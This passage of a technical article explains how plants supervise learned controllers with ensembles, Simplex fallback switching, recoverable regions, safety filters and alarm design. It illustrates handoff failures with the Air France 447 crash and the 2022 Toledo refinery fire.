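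$$\bar\mu_n=\bar\mu_{n-1}+k_n(\mu_n-\bar\mu_{n-1}),\qquad k_n=\frac{\bar\sigma_{n-1}^2}{\bar\sigma_{n-1}^2+\sigma_n^2}$$

where the bars denote the combined result so far. Suppose that it recommends a 50% valve opening with a variance of 1, and a confused member recommends 20% with a variance of 9. Then $k_n$ is 0.1, and the recommendation moves only to 47%. The program then trains each member towards the final consensus, with larger corrections for the less confident ones, and repeats this at every control step. No human has to supply the right answer.

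The researchers first trained the ensembles on 50 recorded runs of an expert controller. In one test, they added a constant error of 0.1 to a joint-angle reading of a four-legged robot, and the robot could no longer walk. During 100 practice episodes, ensembles whose members each received 50% or 70% of the sensor readings regained close to their original performance. An ensemble whose members received all the readings didn't recover, and neither did any ensemble with learning switched off.

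When a joint sensor failed completely, the ensemble recovered only partly. In the last test, noise gradually increased on two sensors of a two-legged running robot. The robot travelled farther before collapsing when the ensemble kept learning.

The method depends on having some members that the fault doesn't affect. That is plausible for one broken sensor, since other measurements often carry similar information. But a new feedstock changes the process for every member, and the consensus may then be wrong. A member's reported confidence may also be misleading. If the member recommending 20% had reported a variance of 1, it would have moved the combined recommendation to 35%. Lemmel and colleagues have not tested several simultaneous sensor faults, shifts linked to the controller's own actions, or a physical robot.

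Unlike a simulated robot, which can fall over repeatedly while it learns, a distillation column can't go through 100 failed episodes. Self-repair could also make monitoring harder, because training the ensemble's members towards the consensus reduces their disagreement even when the consensus is wrong. A program that repairs itself should therefore keep an untouched copy of the original ensemble for comparison. Otherwise the operator could lose the warning that disagreement provides just when the controller has learned something false.

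### What false alarms cost

A monitor that takes a reading every three minutes makes about 175,000 checks a year. With a false alarm rate of 1%, it gives about 1,750 false alarms a year, or nearly five a day. Suppose the column leaves familiar conditions 12 times a year and the monitor detects 11 of these events. If each event counts as a single alarm, only one alarm in 160 is real.

False alarms often come in runs, because successive readings are similar. If an average run contains five alarms and the operator treats it as one event, there are about 350 false events a year, and one event in 33 is real. Investigating the false ones at ten minutes each takes 58 hours a year. An operator who dismisses every alarm without looking will be right 97% of the time, and will have little reason to keep the monitor on during a busy shift. Turning it off means losing the 11 real warnings. The actual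 false alarm rate could be much higher, since the benchmark's 1% comes from a plant whose operating mode never changes.

Raising the limit reduces false alarms but makes the monitor miss more faults. For half of the alarms to be real, the monitor could give only 11 false alarms a year, about one in 16,000 readings. In the two-variable steam example, the T² limit would have to rise from 9.2 to 19.4 to achieve this. The monitor would still detect (1.5, −1.5), whose T² is 45, but would miss (0.8, −0.8), whose T² is 12.8.

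Waiting for three alarms in a row adds a six-minute delay, and how much it reduces false alarms depends on whether they are independent. If they were, a run of three would occur about once in six years. But if each false alarm has a 50% chance of being followed by another, about 440 readings a year will still complete such a run. This is a practical argument for Rato and Reis's statistic, whose successive values are less correlated than those of PCA.

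The harm from a false alarm also depends on what happens next. If the monitor switches the column to a simpler automatic controller, a false alarm may waste some steam without interrupting anyone, so engineers can set a more sensitive limit than they could if every alarm went to the operator.

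## The Simplex design: switching to a simpler controller

Switching to a simpler automatic controller protects the column only if that controller can still return it to safe operation. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha set out in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), turns this condition into a rule for when to switch. A high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe runs the plant. A decision module switches to a simple, verified fallback controller while the fallback can still recover the plant. Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, describes this as combining two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

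The design predates the article and was partly a response to the difficulty of changing control software in factories. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a line manager who refused a process improvement that had already worked in a pilot plant. The technician who wrote the control code had left, and the last attempt to modify it had stopped the process. Simplex was meant to make such changes safe to try on a running plant, even if the new software contained errors.

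The Simplex design suits learned controllers because nobody has to understand the untrusted controller. Sha (2008) explains in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* that it may be impossible to tell whether a complex controller's command is correct, but the command is safe to carry out if the simple controller can stabilise the resulting state. His example of the design in service is the Boeing 777, whose secondary control laws come from the older 747. Engineers must instead prove that the fallback, the switch and the calculation of which states the fallback can recover from are correct.

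### The recoverable region

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (Abdi, Mancuso et al., 2017) defines an admissible state as one that violates no safety limit. The recoverable region is the set of admissible states from which the fallback controller keeps all future states admissible. In Lippi's exoskeleton experiment, for instance, the joint could move to 5 radians, but the conventional controller could pull it back only from within about 1.9 radians.

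The region ends well before the limit because the fallback takes time to stop the process from drifting further. Suppose the level in a tank must stay below 90% and is rising by 2% a minute because the learned controller has left the outlet valve too far closed. The level rises by 2% during the minute the fallback needs to engage. The fallback then opens the outlet steadily, bringing the net inflow to zero over three minutes. The level rises by an average of 1% a minute during that time, adding another 3%. The switch must therefore begin before the level reaches 85%.

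Now suppose that the fallback is a person who needs ten minutes to diagnose the fault before opening the valve in the same way. The level rises by 20 points during the diagnosis and 3 points afterwards, so the handoff must happen by the time the level reaches 67%. The level is then still 23 points below the limit, and the tank may look normal.

The rate matters as much as the level. If the outlet valve always opens at the same speed, stopping a faster rise takes longer, much as a faster car needs a longer braking distance. For a level $L$, a rate of rise $r$ in percent a minute and a delay of $t$ minutes, the recoverable region is

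$$L+rt+0.75\,r^2\le 90$$

If the level rises at 4% a minute, the automatic fallback has to take over by 74%, and the person by 38%.

The decision module also needs a margin for changes between its checks. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a common method, which is to shrink the region by the maximum rate of change multiplied by the time between checks. If the tank's level can rise by at most 2% a minute, checking every minute lowers the automatic switch from 85% to 83%, and checking every five minutes lowers it to 75%.

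### An ellipse as the boundary

Most plants have too many interacting variables for a formula like the tank's. For a linear model, Abdi and colleagues describe a method that finds the fallback and its recoverable region together. The plant follows $\dot x=Ax+Bu$, where $x$ lists the deviations from the setpoints, and the fallback is $u=Kx$. A program searches for the gains $K$ and a matrix $P$ that satisfy

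$$(A+BK)^TP+P(A+BK)\prec 0$$

This condition makes the quantity $x^TPx$, a kind of energy, fall whenever the fallback is in control. The states with $x^TPx\le1$ form an ellipsoid (an ellipse if there are only two variables). Since the energy only falls, a state that starts inside can't leave. If the ellipsoid also lies within the safety limits and the valves' limits, the fallback can recover from anywhere in it.

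Suppose that a column's tray temperature must stay within 10 degrees of its setpoint. Let $x_1$ be the deviation in degrees and $x_2$ its rate of change per minute. With the fallback in control,

$$\dot x_1=x_2,\qquad \dot x_2=-x_1-x_2$$

One suitable ellipse is

$$x^TPx=0.012x_1^2+0.008x_1x_2+0.008x_2^2\le1$$

Differentiating the left side gives $-0.008(x_1^2+x_2^2)$, which is negative everywhere except at the setpoint. The ellipse just touches the 10-degree limits. For a tray that is 8 degrees too hot and cooling by 5 degrees a minute, the left side is 0.65, so the learned controller may continue. If the tray is instead warming by 5 degrees a minute, the left side is 1.29, and the fallback should already be in control.

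The ellipse leaves out some states from which the fallback could recover, including that second state. Solving the equations for it shows that the temperature would peak at only 9.1 degrees above the setpoint. Overestimating the region of recoverable states is unsafe, but Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that underestimating it makes the decision module switch too early and wastes the better controller's performance.

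Valve limits can shrink the region a good deal. Somewhere in this ellipse, the fallback has to change the tray's heating rate by about 12 degrees per minute within one minute. If the steam valve can produce only half that change, the ellipse has to be half as wide, and the learned controller may operate only within 5 degrees of the setpoint.

Abdi and colleagues also describe a predictive switching rule. Before each move, the program calculates what would happen if the learned controller acted for one more interval and the fallback ran from then on. If any predicted state breaks a limit, the fallback takes over immediately.

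In each control cycle of Abdi and colleagues' design, the fallback writes its command to the memory that drives the valve before the learned controller computes its own, so a command is already in place if the learned controller freezes. The decision module overwrites the fallback's command only if the learned controller's command is safe.

### Handing over the valve

Switching controllers can jolt the plant even when switching is the right decision. Suppose the PID formula from earlier has a starting value $u_0$ of 50%, a gain $K_c$ of 2 points per degree and a $\tau_I$ of 10 minutes. The learned controller has the steam valve at 70%, and the tray is steady at 3 degrees too cold. If the PID controller starts with an accumulated error of zero, its output is $50+2\times3=56\%$, so the valve suddenly closes by 14 points even though the tray is too cold.

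If the PID program has instead been adding up the error while on standby, an hour with a 3-degree error gives 180 degree-minutes. When the program takes over, it sets the valve to $50+2\times(3+18)=92\%$, an upward jump of 22 points.

Bumpless transfer avoids both jumps by working backwards from the present valve position $u_{now}$ to the accumulated error that would have produced it:

$$\int e\,dt=\tau_I\left(\frac{u_{now}-u_0}{K_c}-e-\tau_D\frac{de}{dt}\right)$$

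Here the answer is 70 degree-minutes, and the PID controller starts at exactly 70%. While the controller is on standby, the program repeats this calculation every cycle so that the controller is always ready. For more complicated controllers, Sha and colleagues propose running the new controller on live measurements, with its output monitored but unused, until it settles.

A smooth start is not always desirable. If the learned controller has opened the steam valve to 90% and the tray is 5 degrees too hot, a bumpless PID controller begins at 90% and closes the valve by only one point a minute as long as the error stays at 5 degrees. If it started with an accumulated error of zero, it would go straight to 40%, which is abrupt but probably the better response. Engineers therefore have to calculate the recoverable region for the transfer method the plant will use, because a region calculated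 for a fallback that can move the valve immediately is too large for one that starts at the learned controller's setting and changes it slowly.

### Returning control to the learned controller

In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, the decision module switches back from the fallback controller once the system is "safe and stable". If the rule for returning is the reverse of the rule for leaving, the plant can chatter. For example, the tank level reaches 85%, the fallback lowers it to 84.9%, the learned controller raises it again, and the two alternate every few seconds. This wears out valves and can make the plant unstable even if each controller would be stable alone.

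The usual remedy is to leave a gap between the thresholds so that, for example, the fallback takes over at 85% and gives control back at 75%. Jäger and colleagues also describe a minimum dwell time, which keeps a controller active long enough for the disturbance from the last switch to die out.

Neither measure removes the cause. Suppose the fallback lowers the tank level by 1 percentage point a minute, and the learned controller, still wrong about the outlet, then raises it by 2 points a minute. After each switch to the fallback, the level takes about 4 minutes to peak near 90%, 15 minutes to fall to 75% and 5 minutes to return to 85%. The cycle would repeat every 24 minutes, taking the tank close to its limit 60 times a day.

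The program should therefore return control to the learned controller only when the level is safe, the monitors show that conditions are familiar again, and the learned controller's proposed moves, which the program can calculate without applying them, are close to what the fallback is doing. It would also be sensible to limit the number of automatic returns. For example, after a second switch to the fallback in one shift, the fallback could stay in control until an engineer has found the cause.

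### A ladder of fallbacks

One fallback may not be enough, because whatever defeated the learned controller can defeat the PID controller too. Graceful degradation means losing function in planned steps, each of them safe. For the distillation column, the steps might be:

| Step | What happens | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Learned control | The policy sets steam and reflux | Familiar conditions |
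| PID or MPC | Conventional control holds cautious setpoints | Sound sensors, valves with travel left |
| Holding state | Total reflux, with no feed and no product | Steam and cooling water |
| Manual control | The operator moves the valves | Time, practice and correct readings |
| Shutdown | The safety system closes the steam supply | Its own sensors and valves |

Manual control ranks below the holding state because operators need time to act, even though they can do far more than keep a column in total reflux. If the tank's automatic fallback fails to engage at 85%, the level reaches 90% in two and a half minutes, too soon for an operator who needs ten minutes to find the fault. A holding state that stops the flows gives the operator those ten minutes. An alert at 67% would also help, because the operator could start looking nine minutes before the automatic switch.

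The steps also don't have to happen in order. If a level sensor fails, the column might go straight from learned control to the holding state, because a PID controller would depend on the same reading.

The ENEOS column has no second step for its two valves, but Google's data centres had one. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes eight safeguards for a system that Google developed with its AI laboratory DeepMind. Every five minutes, neural networks in the cloud received readings from thousands of sensors and predicted the effects of possible actions. The program discarded low-confidence actions and checked the rest against limits that the operators had set. The local control system then checked the chosen action against its own limits before carrying it out.

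The system also had safeguards for switching from AI control to simpler control. It kept the cloud and the site in constant communication and continuously monitored itself for violations of the safety constraints. If it detected a violation, it automatically moved to a neutral state, with a smooth transfer to prevent sudden changes. Conventional rules on site served as the backup, and operators could leave AI control at any time.

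As Gamble and Gao describe it, the automatic move happens after a constraint is violated, whereas a Simplex switch has to happen before. Moving afterward can still be safe if the constraints lie well inside the temperatures that would damage the servers, but their article doesn't include the margins or how often the backup took over.

As a safeguard, the designers kept the controller in a narrow operating range, accepting smaller savings. Over nine months the improvement in cooling efficiency rose from 12% to around 30%. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) gives savings of around 40% for the earlier system, which only made recommendations. The figures may have different baselines, so the 10-point gap doesn't measure how much the safeguards reduced savings.

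Later work on cooling includes Meta's account of training controllers in a simulator and the 2,000 hours of closed-loop experiments by Zhan and colleagues. Both concern other organisations' systems, so neither shows how Google's safeguards performed after 2018.

### Correcting single actions

A safety filter changes individual actions instead of replacing the controller. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, review several kinds. One uses a control barrier function $b(x)$, which is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. At each step the filter finds the action closest to the learned controller's proposal that satisfies

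$$b(x_{k+1})-b(x_k)\ge-\alpha\,b(x_k)$$

with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 in the simplest case. For the tank, $b$ could be the distance to the limit, $90-L$. With $\alpha=0.2$ and one step a minute, the level may rise by 2% in the next minute when it is at 80%, but only by 1% at 85% and 0.4% at 88%. The learned controller can approach the limit, but ever more slowly.

This barrier works only if the plant can change the inflow at once. If the level is at 85% and rising by 2% a minute, the slow outlet valve can't reduce the rise to 1% a minute in time, so no available action satisfies the condition. A valid barrier has to include the rate of rise, as the recoverable region does. A filter therefore needs much the same knowledge of the plant as a switch does.

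A predictive safety filter plans a backup path from the present state to a small region where a simple controller is known to be safe. If such a path can begin with the learned controller's action, the filter leaves the action unchanged. Otherwise it alters the action as little as possible. This avoids calculating the whole safe set in advance, which can require a grid over every combination of variables. At 100 grid points per variable, two variables need 10,000 points and six need a trillion. But the filter has to solve an optimisation problem in every cycle, and for a nonlinear plant it may not finish in time.

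*Backup-Based Safety Filters* points out that some of these methods assess the learned controller's actions only by whether the backup manoeuvre could recover afterwards. Such a filter may block a good start-up move because the backup couldn't recover from the next state, even though the learned controller could.

Filters can also blend the two controllers' actions instead of choosing between them. *Ellipsoidal Set-Theoretic Design of Robust Safety Filters for Constrained Linear Systems* (Pordal, Sharifi and Baniasad, 2025) describes a filter that mixes in more of the backup's action as the state nears the edge of an ellipsoid that allows for bounded disturbances. This moves the valves more smoothly, but Jäger and colleagues warn that two sound controllers, when combined, can settle at unintended states or cancel each other out. For example, one controller might relieve high pressure by cutting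 the steam by 20 points, and the other by opening the vent and adding 20 points of steam. An equal blend leaves the steam unchanged and opens the vent only half as far.

For operators, the main difference between a switch and a filter is how easily they can notice an intervention. A switch happens at a definite moment and can set off an alarm, but a filter may correct the learned controller hundreds of times a day while the screen still shows normal operation, and the operator finds out only when no acceptable action is left. A plant with a filter should therefore display how often and how strongly the filter intervenes. A rising rate could be an early warning that the controller no longer suits the plant.

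### A test on papermaking and Tennessee Eastman

Recent quantitative tests are mostly simulations. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) addresses whether to let a learned controller run at all, a decision that comes before any switch. One program tests each controller in a simulator under sensor noise, delays and drift, concentrating the tests near the boundary between success and failure. A second program then estimates the controller's probability of failure and uses the conformal method to add a margin based on errors in its past estimates. If the total is at most 5%, the controller may run. If the estimate alone exceeds 5%, the program rejects the controller. If only the total exceeds 5%, the program abstains and a conventional controller runs the plant.

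In tests on a simulated paper mill and the Tennessee Eastman process, an average of 4.4% of the controllers the method approved were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best other approval method. It gave a definite answer in 88.6% of cases. Without the option to abstain, the unsafe share rose to 16.4%, so much of the benefit came from having a fallback and using it when the method abstained.

Approval becomes less reliable as operating conditions move away from the specified ones. The unsafe share was 7.2% when conditions differed by 10% and 19.4% when they differed by 30%. Recalibrating with recent data reduced the 19.4% to 9.2%. A plant that relies on such a test still needs a way to switch controllers during operation, because the test can't reject a controller after a new feedstock arrives.

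The weakest part of the study is its fallback, a cautious form of MPC with safety limits 15% tighter than usual. In the same comparison, a cautious MPC had an unsafe rate of 11.2% and plain PID had 22.3%, so switching to PID isn't automatically safe. Sha's design assumes a verified fallback, but here abstaining may replace an uncertain controller with one that also fails fairly often. The study's score combines limit violations, rare bad outcomes and recovery time, so a failure need not mean an accident.

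### Where the switch fails

The recoverable region is only as accurate as the plant model used to calculate it. If deposits in the tank's outlet double the time needed to stop the rise, from three minutes to six, the level climbs 8 percentage points under the fallback instead of 5. A switch at 85% then ends at 93%, and the switch would have had to happen by 82% to keep the level from passing 90%. On the screen, the design would appear to be working as intended until the level passed 90%.

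The error is worse if engineers build the model from misleading records. In the earlier steam example, the data made steam appear to cool the column. A fallback tuned on those data would push the temperature the wrong way, yet it would appear safe within the calculated region. Engineers should therefore base the fallback and its region on physics or deliberate tests, not on the historian data used to train the learned controller.

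If the learned controller, the decision module and the PID controller all rely on the same sensor, one fault can make them all fail. For example, if the level transmitter sticks at 70% while the tank fills, the learned controller doesn't detect the rise, the decision module classes the state as recoverable, and the PID controller would do nothing even if it were in charge. Abdi and colleagues assume in their proof that faults do not alter sensor readings. *Synergistic Simplex* notes that duplicate systems remain vulnerable to faults they share, and that using different algorithms or kinds of sensor reduces the risk. On the tank, the program could compare the level reading with the flows in and out. If the flow meters show 50 litres a minute more entering than leaving but the level reading doesn't change, at least one instrument is wrong.

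The fallback may also be unsuited to the new conditions. Engineers tune a PID controller for the feed they have. If it then sits unused for three years while the catalyst ages and the feed gets heavier, nobody will have seen it run the plant as it now is. Scheduled periods under the fallback would show whether it still works, though the plant would run less efficiently during them. Jäger and colleagues keep several fallbacks, each with a region calculated for different conditions, and choose among them during operation. On a mobile robot, their decision module took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, less than a tenth of the control period, and it protected the robot from a learned controller's errors. A refinery could keep different tunings for light and heavy crude, though a feed unlike either would still cause trouble.

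Some processes have no safe holding state. Suppose that a reactor releases 100 kilowatts of heat at its setpoint, that this doubles with every 10 degrees, and that full cooling removes 200 kilowatts. Ten degrees above the setpoint, full cooling only just keeps up, and at higher temperatures the reaction releases more heat than it can remove. The reactor can't be held stable there while someone diagnoses the fault, so the ladder has to skip to an action that stops the reaction, such as adding an inhibitor or dumping the contents. That action also takes time, and its own recoverable region sets the last moment to begin. If the reactor is warming by 2 degrees a minute, a person who needs ten minutes would have to start when it is 20 degrees cooler than it will be at that moment, which is below the normal operating temperature.

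## Air France 447: control returned within seconds

Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The pilots had 46 seconds between the autopilot's disconnection and a continuous stall warning. The aircraft had conventional automation and no learned controller, but the accident is relevant to plants because the flight recorders document an abrupt handoff second by second. The fullest account is *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French authority that investigates civil aviation accidents.

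### From disconnection to impact

Shortly after 2 a.m. (UTC), the captain left the cockpit to rest. The autopilot was flying the aircraft through cloud at 35,000 feet. The copilot on the right was the pilot flying, who takes the controls if the autopilot stops, and the copilot on the left was the monitoring pilot.

Eight minutes later, ice crystals probably blocked the pitot probes, tubes that measure the pressure of the oncoming air. The aircraft's computers calculate airspeed from the difference between this pressure and that of the surrounding air, so a blocked probe makes the calculated speed far too low.

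The A330 has three probes, and its flight-control computers normally use the median of the three speeds. If the readings are 275, 274 and 120 knots, the median is 274 and the bad reading does no harm. But if two probes ice up and the readings are 275, 120 and 100, the median is 120. The computers therefore also reject the speeds if the value they are using drops by more than 30 knots in a second. On flight 447, two of the speeds fell within about a second of each other, and the autopilot disconnected.

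| Time after disconnection | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The pilot flying says "I have the controls"; the aircraft rolls right and he pulls the nose up |
| 5 s | A stall warning sounds briefly |
| 11 s | The monitoring pilot says "we've lost the speeds" |
| 31 s | The left-hand speed display is correct again, at 223 knots |
| 46 s | The stall warning starts to sound continuously; the pilot flying sets full thrust and keeps pulling up |
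| About 1 min | The displayed speeds agree again, at 185 knots; the aircraft peaks near 38,000 feet |
| 1 min 37 s | The captain returns; the aircraft is soon falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| 4 min 23 s | The recordings end at impact |

The climb used up the aircraft's speed. If the engines only balance the drag, an aircraft that climbs a height $h$ slows from $v_1$ to

$$v_2=\sqrt{v_1^2-2gh}$$

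A 3,000-foot climb would slow this aircraft from a true airspeed of 461 knots, typical in cruise, to about 380 knots if it only traded speed for height. The actual loss was greater because the engines were producing less thrust than level flight required when the autopilot disconnected, and drag later rose steeply.

A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when its angle to the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, becomes too steep. A slower aircraft needs a larger angle to stay up. In cruise, the A330 flies about 1.5 degrees below the angle that sets off the stall warning, a margin of around 40 knots. By the time the left-hand display recovered, the aircraft had lost about 50 knots.

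### The protection that went with the autopilot

The A330's pilots steer with side-sticks that send electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. In the usual mode, "normal law", the computers limit the angle of attack, so the aircraft won't stall even if a pilot holds the stick fully back.

When the computers rejected the airspeeds, they switched to a mode called "alternate 2B". This removed the limit on the angle of attack, leaving only a warning, and changed how the aircraft responded to sideways movements of the stick. So the pilot flying took over an aircraft that was harder to control in roll and no longer protected from stalling. He overcorrected the roll, moving the stick almost from stop to stop, while also pulling the nose up.

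Pitch control still felt much as before, which may have made the danger harder to notice. On a conventional aircraft, a pilot approaching a stall usually has to pull back more and more. In alternate law the computers keep trimming the aircraft, so it can slow down until it stalls without anyone touching the stick. The steam valve masked the fouled reboiler in a similar way.

All the displayed speeds agreed again after about a minute, but the aircraft stayed in alternate law until it hit the water. Staying in that mode left it with less protection, whereas a Simplex system that stays in its fallback is run by the safer controller.

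### A warning that stopped when the stall got worse

The stall warning depended on the same faulty speed readings. Its threshold varies with Mach number (speed relative to the speed of sound), and the iced probes made the Mach number look very low. This raised the threshold to about 10 degrees and cut the first warnings short. BEA calculates that they should have lasted several seconds, which would have made them harder to dismiss.

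The second fault in the logic was that the computers treat the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and silence the stall warning if all three measured speeds are below 60 knots. The designers did this because the sensors need enough airflow to work and would otherwise give false alarms. But flight 447 stalled so deeply that its measured speeds fell below 60 knots in mid-air. The warning stopped after 54 seconds, when the angle of attack was above 40 degrees.

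About half a minute later, the pilot flying correctly pushed the nose down. This raised the measured speed, which made the angle readings valid again and brought the warning back. On at least two occasions he appears to have responded by pulling up, which was the wrong action but silenced the warning.

The stall warning's stops and starts probably didn't decide the outcome. BEA thinks it was doubtless already too late to regain control when the captain returned to the cockpit, at about the time the warning first stopped. But the stops and starts made it much harder for him to work out what was happening.

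### What the pilots lacked

The pilots had almost no warning of the handoff. The pilot flying had been worried about turbulence, and the crew could hear ice crystals, but nothing indicated a problem with the airspeed probes. The airspeed readings became wrong only a second or two before the autopilot disconnected. The disconnection was much more noticeable than the speed error, and the pilots could tell from it that something had failed, but not what.

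The computers didn't show the crew what had gone wrong either. A check designed to detect blocked pitot probes worked, but the screen that lists failures showed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and automatic thrust. No message indicated that the computers had rejected the airspeeds. The screen also gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have led the crew to think that flying too fast was the main risk. The pilot flying later said he had the impression that they "have speed", and reduced the thrust to idle.

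Two other signals made the diagnosis harder. An alert for leaving the assigned altitude sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning. The flight director, a pair of bars showing the pilot where to steer, disappeared and came back several times. Just before the stall warning, it returned with a target climb of 1,400 feet a minute, so a pilot following it would have kept the nose up.

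Both copilots had practised for unreliable airspeed in a simulator within the previous six months. In that exercise the displayed speeds disagreed, but there was no burst of failure messages like the one they met over the Atlantic. Their stall training took place at around 10,000 feet, where the margins are wider, and they knew the stall warning was coming. They had no training in flying by hand at cruising altitude. More hours of the same exercises might not have helped much, because they lacked the right symptoms and the surprise.

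The pilots also didn't have a shared understanding of the situation. The monitoring pilot noticed the climb and told his colleague several times to descend. The pilot flying agreed and lowered the nose somewhat, but the aircraft kept climbing. Pilots on this aircraft can't easily see how the other is moving his side-stick, and the pilot flying never said what he was trying to do. The monitoring pilot then went back to the failure messages and to calling the captain. When the captain returned, the aircraft was close to the altitude at which he had left it, and neither pilot could explain what had happened while he was away.

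### Pilot error, or design and training

The best evidence for pilot error is a simulation of roughly the first 54 seconds. It indicates that if the pilot flying had made no inputs, the aircraft would have rolled gradually to one side, but its pitch and altitude would have changed little. The pilot therefore had to keep the wings level but did not need to pull up.

Other crews also coped with unreliable airspeed. BEA studied 13 earlier cases on A330s and the similar A340. The autopilot disconnected in every one, but all the aircraft stayed within their safe limits, and their altitude varied by no more than about 1,000 feet apart from deliberate descents. In another case, a TAM flight in 2003, both pilots at first pulled up sharply. They pushed the nose down when the stall warning sounded, and the altitude varied by less than 600 feet.

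The same 13 cases are also the best evidence that pilot error doesn't fully explain the accident. Crews had a procedure for unreliable airspeed, which involved switching off the automatic systems and setting a known pitch and thrust, but none of the 13 crews appears to have used it. Four didn't recognise the problem as unreliable airspeed. In a wider comparison of 17 events, many crews thought the stall warning was inconsistent with what the aircraft was doing. Air France, Airbus and the authorities had accepted the risk of probe icing because they treated the procedure as a safeguard. The earlier crews had survived without using it, which hid the fact that the safeguard wasn't working.

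AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026) cites the agency's earlier finding that Airbus had known of problems with this type of probe since at least 2002. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* quotes the investigators as saying that the European regulator had confirmed the severity of the failure but decided not to require a change of probe. Work to replace the probes began two days before the crash.

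Surprise explains the pilots' first reaction better than their later ones. BEA considers surprise at the disconnection normal for any crew, and finds the first excessive pull on the stick fairly easy to understand. It finds the continued nose-up inputs harder to explain. It suggests several possible reasons without choosing among them, including attention fixed on the roll, an earlier wish to climb out of the cloud, and mental overload.

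The pilot flying caused the stall with his inputs, and another crew might well have avoided it. But a design that depends on the crew's response has to work even when an ordinary crew reacts badly, and the earlier incidents gave good reason to doubt that this design did. Explaining the crash by design and training is therefore more useful for prevention, even if it can't fully account for why this crew crashed and the crews in the earlier incidents didn't.

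The French courts have disagreed about causation. In 2023 a Paris court acquitted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter. The court found errors of "imprudence" but "no indisputable link of causality" with the accident, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). Prosecutors had asked for acquittal but changed their position on appeal. Estado de Minas' *Decisão judicial sobre acidente aéreo Rio-Paris será emitida em maio* (2025) reports their argument that Airbus had underestimated the probe failures and that Air France had not trained crews for them.

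On 21 May 2026, the Paris appeal court convicted Air France and Airbus and fined each the maximum of €225,000. AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026) quotes the court's finding that they were "solely and entirely responsible". The presiding judge said the lower court had overlooked the chain of causes within which the pilots acted. Airbus still points to the crew's decisions, and AP reports that both companies said they would appeal, so the verdict isn't final. The court ruled on criminal liability, which is different from how much each factor contributed to the crash.

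### What carries over to a plant

Most plants give an operator more time than the crew of flight 447 had. A distillation column can usually still be recovered after drifting for 46 seconds, by which point flight 447 was already leaving its safe range. Some processes, such as a reactor that produces heat faster than its cooling can remove it, give operators about as little time as the crew had and may not allow an earlier handoff.

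The remedy is then a first response that requires no diagnosis. On the A330, that meant holding a known pitch and thrust until the probes cleared, which generally takes a minute or two. A column might hold its valves in place for a minute after a sensor fault, or switch to a PID loop that doesn't use the doubtful reading. Either would keep a brief fault from becoming an emergency, if the process can tolerate the delay.

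The lessons about pilot training also apply to plants, with some changes. Operators can practise running the real column by hand on a quiet day, whereas pilots can't practise stalls with passengers on board. But planned manual shifts have the same weakness as the pilots' simulator sessions, because everyone knows what is coming. Operators also need practice with sudden disconnections, contradictory readings and the alarms that would accompany them.

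A plant alarm could easily follow the same logic as the stall warning. Suppose a program silences a column's high-temperature alarm whenever the sensor's reading is invalid. If the column gets so hot that the reading exceeds the sensor's range, the alarm stops, and the operator may think the column is recovering. An invalid reading should set off its own alarm.

Many plants can stop, which is their greatest difference from an aircraft in flight. Closing the steam supply to a column interrupts production, but an aircraft over the ocean has no equivalent way to stop. A plant's separate safety instrumented system should also keep working after a fault that disconnects the controller. The A330's stall protection failed along with the autopilot because both relied on the same airspeed measurements.

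That separation covers only the limits built into the safety system. A learned controller may have other limits in its own software, such as a cap on how fast a valve can move, and these can stop applying when an operator switches to manual. If the rule-based limits on the ENEOS column apply only to the learned controller's commands, they no longer apply as soon as an operator takes over the two valves.

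## The 2022 Toledo refinery fire: operators in an unfamiliar plant

Unlike an aircraft in flight, most plants can be stopped, but someone has to decide to stop them. On 20 September 2022, staff at a BP-run refinery near Toledo, Ohio, spent a day trying to keep a damaged process running. That evening two of them, the brothers Ben and Max Morrissey, suffered fatal burns in a fire. The refinery relied on ordinary control loops, alarms and people, with no learned controller involved. The accident is relevant because its operators had to run a process in a condition they had never seen, and operators could face the same problem when a learned controller fails.

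The main account of the fire is the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024). The Board is a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but doesn't regulate or fine companies.

### How naphtha could reach the furnaces

The refinery's crude tower is a large distillation column. Naphtha, a light, flammable liquid, leaves the top as vapour, condenses, and collects in an overhead drum. From there it normally flows to a hydrotreater and a gas plant. A third line leads to storage.

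The gas plant has an absorber tower, where naphtha absorbs sulphur compounds from a stream of gas. The cleaned gas then goes to the mix drum, which blends fuel gas for the refinery's furnaces and boilers. A bypass line, meant to carry only gas, connects the tower's gas inlet to the mix drum. If naphtha fills the tower up to the inlet, it spills into the bypass and can flow through the mix drum to the furnaces.

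### A misread gauge and a broken pipe

The trouble began at about 7:10 p.m. the evening before the fire, when an operator partly closed the water outlet on the overhead drum. Some water always collects at the bottom of this drum, and if it rises too high it flows out with the naphtha. During maintenance that summer, engineers had installed a new water gauge with a different calibration. Nobody had told the operators that water would now spill over at a reading of 69%, where the old gauge would have read 100%. By midnight the gauge had levelled off at 69%, and water was leaving with the naphtha.

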